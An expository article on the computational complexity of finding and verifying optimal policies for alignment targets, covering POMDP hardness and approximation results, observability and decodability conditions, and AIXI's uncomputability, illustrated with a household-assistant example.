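# When a Well-Defined Optimal Policy Exists but Cannot Be Found or Verified

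## Existing, being findable and being checkable

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of its theory expresses that intention mathematically as an *alignment target*, a standard people use to judge a system's behaviour. The target is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take after each possible history of observations. An *optimal policy* has an expected total reward at least as high as that of any other policy.

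An exactly stated target still leaves three questions open. Does a best policy exist? Can anyone compute it, or learn it from data and people, with the time and data available? Can anyone confirm that a given policy is the best, or close to it?

An optimal solution can exist even when it is hard to find or verify. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group called a clique. A largest clique exists because the network is finite, but no known method finds large cliques significantly faster than trying every group. Checking a proposed group of 300 takes only 44,850 look-ups, one per pair. But those look-ups do not rule out a clique of 301, so it can still be hard to tell whether the group is a largest clique.

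Alignment research has focused more on finding an optimal policy than on checking whether a policy is optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that most work on teaching values to a machine aims for the machine to eventually converge on the teacher's values, but gives no way to check whether it has.

### A household assistant that cannot see its owner's preference

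Suppose a robot assistant decides each evening whether to tidy its owner's desk or leave it alone. The owner has a fixed preference, and the assistant starts out treating the two possibilities as equally likely. It earns 1 point each evening it does what the owner prefers and 0 otherwise. It never sees the points, only whether the owner looks pleased or annoyed the next morning, and the look matches the owner's real opinion four times in five.

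If the assistant could see the preference, this would be a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the decision-maker sees the current state, and that state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Because the assistant can't see the preference, this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees only signals of a hidden state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by finite sets of states, actions and observations, the probabilities that link them, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, the number of decisions. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward over the H decisions.

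Researchers model real assistance in much the same way. In *NOPA* (2023), a home helper sees the whole state of the world except the goal of the person it is helping, which it infers from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) contrasts such hidden-goal problems with the fully visible case, where the robot knows the goal and the game between person and robot reduces to an ordinary MDP in which the two act as one player.

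With two evenings, the assistant has eight deterministic policies, meaning ones that don't randomize. Each consists of a first action, an action to follow a pleased look and an action to follow an annoyed one. Repeating the first action after a pleased look and switching after an annoyed one has value 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Policies that ignore the look have value 1.0, and those that do the opposite of what it suggests have value 0.7. Two policies, one that starts by tidying and one that doesn't, share the best value of 1.3. An assistant that knew the preference would score 2. Better planning cannot recover the missing 0.7, because the loss comes from not knowing the preference.

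### Why a best policy exists, and how many candidates there are

The same reasoning covers every finite case. If the numbers of observations, actions and decisions are all finite, there are finitely many histories and therefore finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one of them has the highest value. Randomising cannot improve on that value. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) points out that fixing the random seed of a randomised policy makes it deterministic. The value of a randomised policy is therefore an average of the values of deterministic policies, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

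That last step depends on judging policies by an average. Bovy and colleagues also study policies judged by their worst case over several possible environments, and randomness can help in that setting. Suppose the assistant must guarantee a score whichever preference the owner has. Over two evenings, no deterministic policy can guarantee more than 1.0, but tossing a coin on the first evening and then following the look guarantees an expected score of 1.3.

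Before decision t, the assistant has seen t − 1 looks, which can form 2^(t−1) different sequences. Over H decisions, that makes 2^H − 1 possible histories. A deterministic policy assigns one of two actions to each history, so there are 2^(2^H − 1) policies. That is about 2.1 billion for H = 5 and about 9 × 10^307 for H = 10. A computer that evaluated a billion policies a second would take about two seconds to evaluate them all for H = 5 and 292 years for H = 6.

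Published counts are sometimes larger because they include the agent's own past actions in a history, as well as its observations. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) defines policies over such histories, which gives the assistant 2^341 policies at H = 5. The additional policies behave identically to ones already counted, because a deterministic policy fixes the assistant's past actions and the duplicates differ only on histories that never occur.

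A problem can have a long list of possible rules and still be easy. Replacing the two looks with two visible states leaves the number of rules from histories to actions unchanged, but lets dynamic programming solve the problem quickly. This method starts at the last decision, finding the best action in each state and recording its value. It then moves back one decision at a time, choosing the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, and recording that sum. With ten decisions, two states and two actions, it evaluates at most 40 combinations of decision, state and action. When the numbers of states, actions and decisions are all at most K, Dobson and colleagues put the running time on the order of K^4 steps. The method works because the current state contains everything in the past that matters for the future, so all histories that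 end in the same state share a best continuation.

POMDPs have no such shortcut in general. The decision-maker can compress a history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, but the number of beliefs that can arise may grow exponentially with the horizon. Some POMDPs are still easy, including the assistant's. Only the number of past looks that pointed towards tidying and the number that pointed towards leaving the desk alone matter. That gives 55 distinct situations over ten evenings, and the best policy is to follow the majority of looks. So anyone who claims that planning is hard has to say which instances they mean.

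### What "near-best" means

Brown and colleagues give the definition of near-alignment that much of the later theory uses. Given a reward function R, a policy π is *ε-value aligned* in an environment if and only if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected return under R that any policy can achieve from state s, and V^π(s) is the expected return of π from s. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0.

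The words "every state" make this a strict standard. A robot that runs a house perfectly but mishandles a kitchen fire fails if the loss in that state exceeds ε, however rare fires are. ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles every shortfall. A machine whose own reward function differs from R can still be exactly aligned, because the definition concerns results under R and infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy.

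Brown and colleagues assume that the state is visible. If the owner's preference were hidden, their formula would compare the assistant with a rival that knows what the owner wants. When the owner prefers an untouched desk, the best policy that starts by tidying has an expected score of 0.8 out of a possible 2. The formula would count this as a shortfall of 1.2, although no policy with the same information has a higher value overall. For POMDPs, the reasonable comparison is with the best policy that receives the same signals.

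In a small MDP, checking for exact alignment is straightforward. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) describes policy iteration, a procedure whose stopping rule doubles as a test of optimality. The test solves one linear equation per state to get the policy's value, then checks in each state whether changing only the next action would do better. If no such change helps in any state, the policy is optimal. Outside such cases, the definition is awkward to apply because it refers to V\*, the value of a best policy. Measuring a shortfall requires knowing or at least bounding V\*, even if nobody can find a best policy.

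### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the length of its description. It deals mainly with yes-or-no questions, so theorists recast planning as what Bovy and colleagues call the value problem, which is deciding whether a given decision process has a policy with value at least a given number B. For the assistant with two evenings, the answer is yes at B = 1.2 and no at B = 1.4.

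The main tool is the *reduction*, a fast translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, to find 300 people who are mutual strangers, we can redraw the network so that it links two people exactly when they are not friends, then look for a clique. A fast algorithm for finding cliques would therefore find strangers quickly too, so if no fast algorithm exists for strangers, none exists for cliques. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

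| Class | Yes-or-no questions in it | Example | Does hardness for the class exclude a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length | Does this MDP have a policy worth at least B? | No |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a checker can confirm quickly | Does this network contain a clique of 300? | Only if P ≠ NP |
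| coNP | Every "no" has a short certificate | Does this circuit give an acceptable output on every input? One bad input proves "no" | Only if P ≠ NP |
| PSPACE | An algorithm answers them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a game with a limited number of moves? | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that a checker can confirm in exponential time | Can three colours separate all linked points in a network of 2^n points, when a short program says which points have links? | Yes |
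| EXPSPACE | An algorithm answers them with an exponential amount of memory | Do two text-search patterns match the same strings, when patterns may contain a "repeat this part twice" operator? | Yes |

*Undecidable* problems are harder than any in the table, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every instance, however long it runs. The classic example is deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. Another example is the value problem for POMDPs that run forever with discounted rewards.

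The last column affects how conclusively a theorem shows that a problem is intractable. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) calls PSPACE-hard problems "apparently" intractable. It calls problems that are hard for EXP, the class of questions answerable in exponential time, "certainly" intractable, because P is known to differ from EXP. NEXP and EXPSPACE both contain EXP, so hardness for either is just as conclusive.

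Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, though several related assumptions had just been disproved. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the standard NP-complete problem 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that consequences drawn from the hypothesis may still be true. But the hypothesis no longer supports them, and they include a lower bound that Dobson and colleagues cite for planning in POMDPs with informative signals. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives a reason to regard P ≠ NP as better founded than the disproved assumptions. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield one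 for every problem in NP, and Gasarch knew of no comparable theorem supporting the other assumptions. In November, Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, VP ≠ VNP, but Fortnow shows in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not separate P from NP.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would establish only *worst-case hardness*, meaning that no efficient algorithm handles every instance. Fortnow notes that solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. Lusena and colleagues say their own theorems have the same limit, since fast algorithms may come close to the optimum on many POMDPs even though nobody can guarantee that they always will.

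Two further measures count information instead of computing time. *Query complexity* is the number of questions needed to learn or decide something. Identifying which of a million possible preference profiles an owner has takes up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Checking one suspected profile takes a single question, if the owner can say whether it is exactly right. *Sample complexity* is the number of observed examples or trials needed for a given confidence. The household assistant needs seven mornings to identify the preference with 95% reliability. If the owner's looks indicated the preference correctly only 55% of the time, it would need about 270 mornings, and at 50% no number of mornings would be enough.

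### Targets that fail to define a best policy

None of these measures apply if the target itself does not exist. The long-run average reward per step is a common target, but it need not exist. If a policy earns 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Lusena and colleagues handle such cases by convention, in effect using the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

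A target can also give every policy a value and still have no best one. Suppose stopping on day n earns a reward of 1 − 1/n and never stopping earns nothing. Stopping a day later always gives a higher reward, so no policy is optimal, although for any ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of 1. An instruction such as "keep the household happy" has a more basic problem, because it gives no way to score policies at all.

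A more careful definition can fix all of these by adding a convention, a deadline or a scoring rule. The household assistant's target is already well defined. Even in a large home with hundreds of possible preferences and a horizon of a year, a best policy still exists, by the same counting argument. Finding or recognising that policy depends on computing time and evidence, which a more precise definition of the target would not provide.

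## Theorems on computing the best policy in a partly observed world

A decision-maker that sees the current state can ignore how it came about, but one that sees only signals needs to remember its past actions and signals, because the same signal may call for different actions after different histories. If the household assistant's owner looks pleased one morning, that is evidence for tidying only if the assistant tidied the evening before. A single annoyed look should not change the plan if eight earlier looks supported it.

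The assistant can update its belief, the probability it gives each hidden state, one evening at a time. Suppose the current belief is b, the assistant takes action a and then receives signal y. Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

b′(s) ∝ O(y | s) × Σ_s′ T(s | s′, a) b(s′).

T(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s′ to state s, and O(y | s) is the probability of signal y in state s. Suppose the probability that the owner wants a tidy desk starts at 50%. One look that favours tidying raises it to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If one look favours tidying and the other favours not tidying, the probability returns to 50%.

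The belief keeps everything in the history that matters for the future, so a planner can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But beliefs vary continuously, and dynamic programming needs a finite list of states. The assistant avoids this problem because its owner's preference never changes, so the order of the looks does not matter. If the preference instead flipped overnight with probability 10%, a look in favour of tidying followed by a look against it would leave a 42% probability that the owner wants tidying, while the same looks in reverse order would leave 58%. Ten evenings could then produce up to 1,023 distinct situations instead of 55.

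A planner can work through every history, or it can round beliefs to a grid. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives running times for both. Working through histories takes about (OA)^H steps for O signals, A actions and H decisions. Using a grid takes about (poly(H)/ε)^S steps for S hidden states and error ε, where poly(H) is some fixed power of H. With two hidden states, a grid in steps of 10 percentage points has 11 points. With 20 states it has about 20 million, and with 100 states about 4 × 10^13. Researchers call the exponential growth in H the *curse of history* and the exponential growth in S the *curse of dimensionality*.

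### Why exact planning is PSPACE-hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete when the decision-maker can observe the state only partially. When the state is fully visible, the problem is P-complete, so polynomial-time algorithms exist, but running them on many processors at once probably can't make them much faster.

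Polynomial memory is enough because a computer can walk through the tree of histories one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and a few running totals. The search may take exponential time, but the memory it needs grows only with the horizon.

The hardness proof starts from quantified formulas, such as "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. This one is true, because y can always take the opposite value to x. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The reduction turns a formula into a POMDP as follows:

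1. The process picks one of the bracketed conditions, called clauses, at random and hides the choice.
2. It goes through the variables in order. For a "for every" variable, it flips a coin and shows the result. For a "there is" variable, the decision-maker picks the value.
3. At the end, the decision-maker loses 1 point if the values fail to satisfy the hidden clause, and otherwise loses nothing.

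Every clause and every sequence of coin flips has some chance of occurring, so a policy has an expected score of 0 only if it satisfies all the clauses however the coins land. Such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true. In the example, setting y to the opposite of x always satisfies both clauses. If the decision-maker had to choose y before seeing x, the formula would be false, because for either value of y, one outcome of the coin would break one of the two clauses. The best expected score would then be −1/4.

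The problem would be trivial if the decision-maker could see the clause. It would set y to true for the first clause and to false for the second, and never lose. Because the clause is hidden, the decision-maker has to find a single set of values that satisfies all the clauses.

Golowich and colleagues also credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis with a theorem that optimal policies have no polynomial-size description unless PSPACE equals Σ₂P, the class of questions of the form "is there a short object that passes every short test?" Suppose every POMDP from the reduction had an optimal policy that a short, fast program could carry out. Then a formula would be true exactly when some short program satisfies the hidden clause for every choice of clause and every sequence of coin flips. Whether such a program exists is a Σ₂P question, so every problem in PSPACE would belong to Σ₂P, which few complexity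 theorists expect.

This obstacle is separate from running time, because a developer with unlimited time to plan before deployment could still end up with a policy too large to store. Golowich and colleagues extend the result to near-optimal policies. These have no description of even quasipolynomial size (slightly more than polynomial) unless the exponential hierarchy, a larger family of complexity classes, collapses.

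Restricting the search to policies small enough to store makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. Mundhenk (2000), in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, proved that finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP. PP is a class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a process's random outcomes succeed, and NP^PP contains the problems a guess-and-check procedure could solve if it got instant answers to PP problems. Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is PP-complete.

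### How close to the optimum a fast algorithm can get

The reduction does not show that planning is hard when small errors are allowed. If a false formula has 10 clauses and 30 coin flips, the best policy's expected loss can be as small as one ten-billionth of a point. A planner with an error larger than this could not distinguish the loss from zero.

Lusena and colleagues closed much of this loophole. They asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could always achieve a fixed fraction of the best value. They defined an ε-approximation as one that achieves at least (1 − ε) times the best value on every POMDP with non-negative rewards, so at ε = 0.99, one per cent of the optimum would be enough. Their results hold for every ε below 1.

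| What the decision-maker sees | What its action may depend on | Horizon | Guarantee sought | What a polynomial-time algorithm would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Latest signal | Finite | A fixed fraction of the best value | P = NP |
| Signals | Latest signal | Finite | At least the average policy's value | P = NP |
| Signals | Latest signal and time | Finite | A fixed fraction of the best value | P = NP |
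| Nothing | Time | Finite | A fixed fraction of the best value | P = NP |
| Signals | Whole history | Finite | An estimate within a fixed fraction of the best value | P = PSPACE |
| Signals | Latest signal | Infinite, discounted or average reward | A fixed fraction of the best value | P = NP |
| Signals or nothing | Time or whole history | Infinite, average reward | An estimate within a fixed fraction of the best value | No algorithm exists, fast or slow |
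| The state, in a full list of states | State | Finite | Within a constant k of the best value | Nothing surprising, since fast exact algorithms exist |
| The state, in a compressed description | State | Finite | Within a constant k of the best value | P = EXP, which is false |

The proof for policies that use only the latest signal again starts from 3-SAT. Its POMDP has one state for each occurrence of a variable in the formula, but the signal shows only the variable's name, so a policy must give a variable the same value everywhere. In the basic version, a policy earns 1 if its values satisfy the whole formula and 0 otherwise, so finding a policy that earns anything means finding values that satisfy the formula. The same construction shows that it is hard to guarantee finding even an average policy, although a policy drawn at random achieves the average in expectation, by definition.

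For policies that depend on time, Lusena and colleagues use repetition to widen the gap between the best values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. In a single round, an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula can pass with probability 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. They therefore run m² rounds and give a reward only if the policy passes all of them. With 10 clauses and 100 rounds, the best value is 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most about 0.00003 for an unsatisfiable one. An algorithm that guaranteed even one per cent of the optimum could therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

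Policies that use the whole history require a more elaborate construction, because a policy could give a variable one value early on and a different one later. The POMDP therefore stores the value of one randomly chosen variable in its hidden state, and a policy that contradicts this value while the formula is being checked earns nothing from then on. The proof also uses a theorem by Adi Shamir to obtain formulas that the decision-maker can satisfy either almost always or almost never. With 20 variables, 10,000 rounds and an error of about one in a thousand, the best value is above 9,990 in the first case and below 50 in the second. The result concerns algorithms that only have to estimate the best value, since writing out the policy could itself take exponential space.

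Allowing an error of k points, rather than a fraction of the best value, doesn't make planning easier when the rewards can be rescaled. If a planner always comes within 5 points of the best value, multiplying every reward by a million before running it reduces the error to at most 0.000005 points on the original scale. According to Golowich and colleagues, estimating the best value to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard even when each reward lies between 0 and 1.

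The difficulty in the table's last row comes from the number of states. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its world has 400 states, formed by combining six features: the robot's location, how tidy the laboratory is, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so 100 such features give about 10^30 states, although the description stays short. Planning can then take time exponential in the length of the description, even though nothing is hidden. However, the proof by Lusena and colleagues relies on rewards too large to write in a polynomial number of digits, so it does not cover targets with rewards of ordinary size.

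### Problems with no deadline

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP that runs forever, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. Their proof adapts an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that change state at random as they read a string. No algorithm can decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a threshold. A plan carried out without observations is a string of actions, so the two problems are closely related. Their theorem covers discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward and the goal of avoiding certain states.

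Madani and colleagues add that their results apply to the corresponding approximation problems. For discounted reward this needs a qualification, because a planner can approximate the best value by cutting off the horizon. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous step's. Everything after step N is then worth at most

0.99^N / (1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99^N,

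which falls below 0.1 at N = 688. So the best policy for the first 688 steps, followed by any actions at all, comes within 0.1 of the best value for the infinite problem. A computer could in principle find that policy, since the shortened problem is finite. But with only two possible signals there are already about 10^207 histories to consider.

The cut-off also shows where the undecidability comes from. Suppose we ask whether the best value exceeds 50. Planning over ever longer horizons gives a lower bound on the value, and adding the most the ignored steps could be worth gives an upper bound. Eventually the lower bound passes 50 if the value is above 50, or the upper bound drops below 50 if the value is below it. The procedure runs forever only when the value is exactly 50, and no algorithm can recognise that case every time. Approximating the value to within 0.1 therefore avoids the undecidability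 of discounted problems, though not the running time. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that approximation is also possible, and that an algorithm can confirm values above a threshold, for a wider class of problems in which the transition probabilities are uncertain.

Average reward allows no such cut-off, since the first thousand or million steps contribute nothing to a long-run average. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) attributes the difficulty mainly to the lack of a contraction property, meaning that averaging, unlike discounting, doesn't shrink errors about the distant future at every step. Lusena and colleagues showed that approximation is impossible for average reward, even when the decision-maker sees nothing. Their construction turns any computer program into a POMDP. If the program eventually stops, one policy has an average reward close to 1. If it never stops,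 every policy has an average close to 0. Even a rough estimate of the best average would therefore reveal whether the program stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

The problem of reaching a goal eventually, with no time limit, is similar. In *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that sees nothing and can either wait or commit. Waiting may move it into a position from which committing succeeds, but committing too early fails permanently. If each wait has a one-half chance of moving the agent into that position, committing after ten waits succeeds 99.9% of the time. Waiting longer always raises the chance of success, but no policy succeeds with certainty. In general, no algorithm can decide whether an agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close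 to 1. If the agent has only a fixed, small amount of memory, the question becomes decidable, and Asadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete.

### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

The undecidability theorems and the algorithms are unconditional, as is the conclusion that planning from compressed descriptions is intractable. Exact planning in POMDPs is also proved to be PSPACE-hard, but the conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

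P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP implies it, because PSPACE contains NP, and it could be true even if P = NP. The results about policies that use the whole history therefore depend on a safer assumption than those about policies that use only the latest signal. The theorem on description size depends on PSPACE ≠ Σ₂P, which nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

P versus NP remains open, and none of the planning theorems above relies on the related hypotheses that were disproved in October 2026. Only a polynomial-time algorithm for a whole class of problems that appear to need exponential time would overturn the conclusions that depend on P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE.

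### Planning with informative signals

In the reduction from quantified formulas, the decision-maker never learns anything about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens if every signal carries at least some information about the state. They call a POMDP *γ-observable* if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs b and b′,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁.

Oᵀb is the distribution of signals that belief b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences. The condition requires that very different beliefs predict noticeably different signals. For the household assistant, whose owner's looks are right 80% of the time, γ is 0.6. At 55% it would be 0.1, and at 50% it would be 0. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2, however many states there are.

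Their algorithm uses only the last L actions and signals. For each possible sequence of them, it assumes that all states were equally likely L steps ago and updates that guess by Bayes' rule. It then runs dynamic programming over the sequences as though the resulting beliefs were exact. This works because of *filter stability*, which means that repeated Bayesian updating tends to reduce the effect of a wrong starting belief. Individual signals can push the true and approximate beliefs further apart, but Golowich and colleagues proved that the expected distance between them shrinks exponentially, whatever policy the agent follows. An earlier analysis had established only a polynomial rate, which was too slow because small errors add up over the horizon, and controlling them would have required a window longer than the horizon.

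The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best value in time

H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. For fixed γ this is *quasipolynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size K = 1,000, K^(ln K) is about 5 × 10^20, compared with about 10^301 for 2^K.

The constants make this guarantee impractical. The detailed proof shows that a certain measure of the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2^40 per step. At γ = 0.6, reducing that measure by 63% would take about 8.5 trillion steps, and a window that long would cover the whole history in any realistic task. Actual forgetting can be much faster. For the household assistant with a fixed preference, a short calculation gives an error bound that falls by a fifth with every look.

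Even when every pair of states produces different signals, γ can be 0. Suppose one type of owner always looks pleased at a tidy desk, another always looks annoyed, and a third looks pleased half the time. Any two types give different signals, but an even chance of the first two predicts the same look on a given morning as certainty about the third, so γ is 0. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound on running time for POMDPs that meet only the pairwise condition.

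They used the same hypothesis to show that quasipolynomial time is nearly the best possible for observable POMDPs. Each round of their construction hides a clause and reveals the true state with probability γ at each step. A policy can set many variables at once, so rounds are short, and in some of them the true state never appears. With enough rounds, even a policy that exploits every revelation will eventually face a clause without seeing the true state.

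The exponential time hypothesis turned out to be false, so this lower bound no longer follows from it, but the reduction is still valid and implies a weaker result. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into an observable POMDP of size roughly n^7 × e^(2√(γn)). For fixed γ, a polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(√n)), where O(√n) means at most a constant times √n. Refuting the hypothesis did not require an algorithm this fast. If 3-SAT takes longer than this, then no polynomial-time planner exists for observable POMDPs, though assuming only P ≠ NP would not be enough to reach that conclusion.

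### A condition that a computer can check

To rely on observability, a designer has to know γ, and Dobson and colleagues proved that computing the best γ for a given set of signals is NP-hard in the worst case. They propose a weaker condition that is easier to check. A POMDP is *ρ-decodable* if, at every step, some rule can guess the hidden state from the latest signal alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The rule may randomise. If K(y | s) is the probability of signal y in state s, and D(s | y) is the probability that the rule guesses s after seeing y, the largest possible ρ solves this problem:

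maximise ρ subject to Σ_y K(y | s) D(s | y) ≥ ρ for every state s,

where the guesses for each signal have non-negative probabilities that sum to 1. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve in polynomial time. For the household assistant the answer is ρ = 0.8, which it achieves by taking each look at face value.

Observability implies decodability, with ρ at least a constant times γ². Decodability also covers cases that observability excludes, such as a world with more states than signals. If each signal can come from at most m states, guessing evenly among those states gives ρ = 1/m.

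Dobson and colleagues prove that planning within ε of the optimum takes time at most

poly(input size) × (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

for constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, which is quasipolynomial for fixed ρ. Their argument doesn't need the filter to forget quickly. If ρ = 0.1, the last 66 signals include at least one correct guess with probability above 99.9%. A planner that knew which guess was the latest correct one could work out the current belief from that point on and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each of the 66 possible times. That summary, together with the recent actions, signals and guesses, takes up far less space than the full history, and the planner can round it to a grid. The current belief may still depend on the distant past, but the summary captures that dependence closely enough.

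Fast forgetting can fail under a natural alternative to observability that measures distances between beliefs by squared differences. Dobson and colleagues give an example that meets this condition with a fixed constant, but where the number of steps needed to forget a wrong starting belief grows in proportion to the number of states. Their algorithm still handles this example in quasipolynomial time.

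### Would a person's preferences meet these conditions?

Dobson and colleagues mention a carer who has to use a baby's fussiness and the time since its last feed to judge whether it is hungry. Neither they nor Golowich and colleagues test their conditions on real people, so what follows is inference.

If the hidden state is a detailed profile of what someone wants, decodability looks hard to satisfy. The definition limits ρ to at most O/S, the number of signals divided by the number of states, because the probabilities the rule assigns to the states after each signal must add up to 1. If the only signals are a pleased look and an annoyed look, and there are a million possible profiles, ρ is at most 0.000002. The factor 1/ρ in the exponent of the running time is then at least 500,000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

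Exact planning can be PSPACE-hard even when the hidden preference is fixed. In the reduction from quantified formulas, the hidden clause never changes, and the decision-maker is like a helper whose client has one of m possible wishes and gives no hint about which one. Real people do give hints, and evidence about a fixed preference accumulates over time. But both conditions apply to each step's signal separately, so one morning when the owner is away reduces γ to 0 even if every other morning is informative. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a condition that spans several steps would allow similar algorithms.

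A designer has more influence over the signals than over the person. An assistant can ask a question instead of watching faces, and a language model's users can answer in sentences, which allows far more signals than two looks. The designer can also reduce S by merging profiles that call for the same actions. For example, a robot that only tidies desks does not need to distinguish people by their taste in music. With a few relevant preferences and direct answers that are usually right, ρ could be well above one half.

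However, the linear programme can check only the probabilities it is given. The link between what people want and what they say or show is uncertain, but both planning theorems assume that the planner knows it exactly. In assistance games, where the person and the machine share a reward function that only the person knows, a wrong model of the person's signals gives a wrong ρ as well as a wrong policy.

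A high ρ also doesn't mean that the best policy serves the person well. If the owner has only two possible preferences and the looks carry no information, guessing at random still gives ρ = 0.5. The theorem then guarantees that a near-optimal policy can be found in quasipolynomial time, but that policy can do no better than guessing, which earns half a point an evening on average.

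## Optimal agents that no computer can run, and the best program a computer can run

The planning theorems assume that the decision-maker knows the probabilities that govern its world. An assistant in a new household would have to learn them. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced AIXI, a theoretical agent that assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment. AIXI considers all such programs, gives shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. An optimal policy for maximizing this expected reward exists, but no computer can run it.

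### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the action at step k, in slightly simplified notation, as

a_k = argmax_a max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q).

The sum is over every environment program q that would have produced the past percepts in response to the past actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each policy p agrees with the past actions and takes action a next. V(p, q) is the total reward from step k to the horizon when policy p acts in environment q.

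Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 100 bits and one of 110. The shorter one gets 2^10 = 1,024 times as much weight. It predicts 1 point for tidying the desk and none for leaving it alone, while the longer one predicts 2,000 points for leaving it alone and none for tidying. AIXI leaves the desk alone, because the weighted reward is 1 × 2,000 = 2,000 for leaving it alone and 1,024 × 1 = 1,024 for tidying.

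AIXI is optimal only on this weighted average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, and no agent could. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. The action that leads to 1 in one world leads to 0 in the other, so whichever action an agent takes first, it would get 0 forever in one of them.

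A best policy exists under mild conditions. Leike and Hutter, whose theorems come next, assume finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and a discount that makes the total reward finite. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the existence result from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function over histories, so the agent's objective need not be a reward signal.

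### Why no program can compute it

The sum runs over infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing another percept. A computer can raise its estimate of the total weight towards the true value by simulating more programs for longer. But it has no general way to determine whether a program that hasn't yet produced its next percept ever will, so it can't calculate how much weight is still missing.

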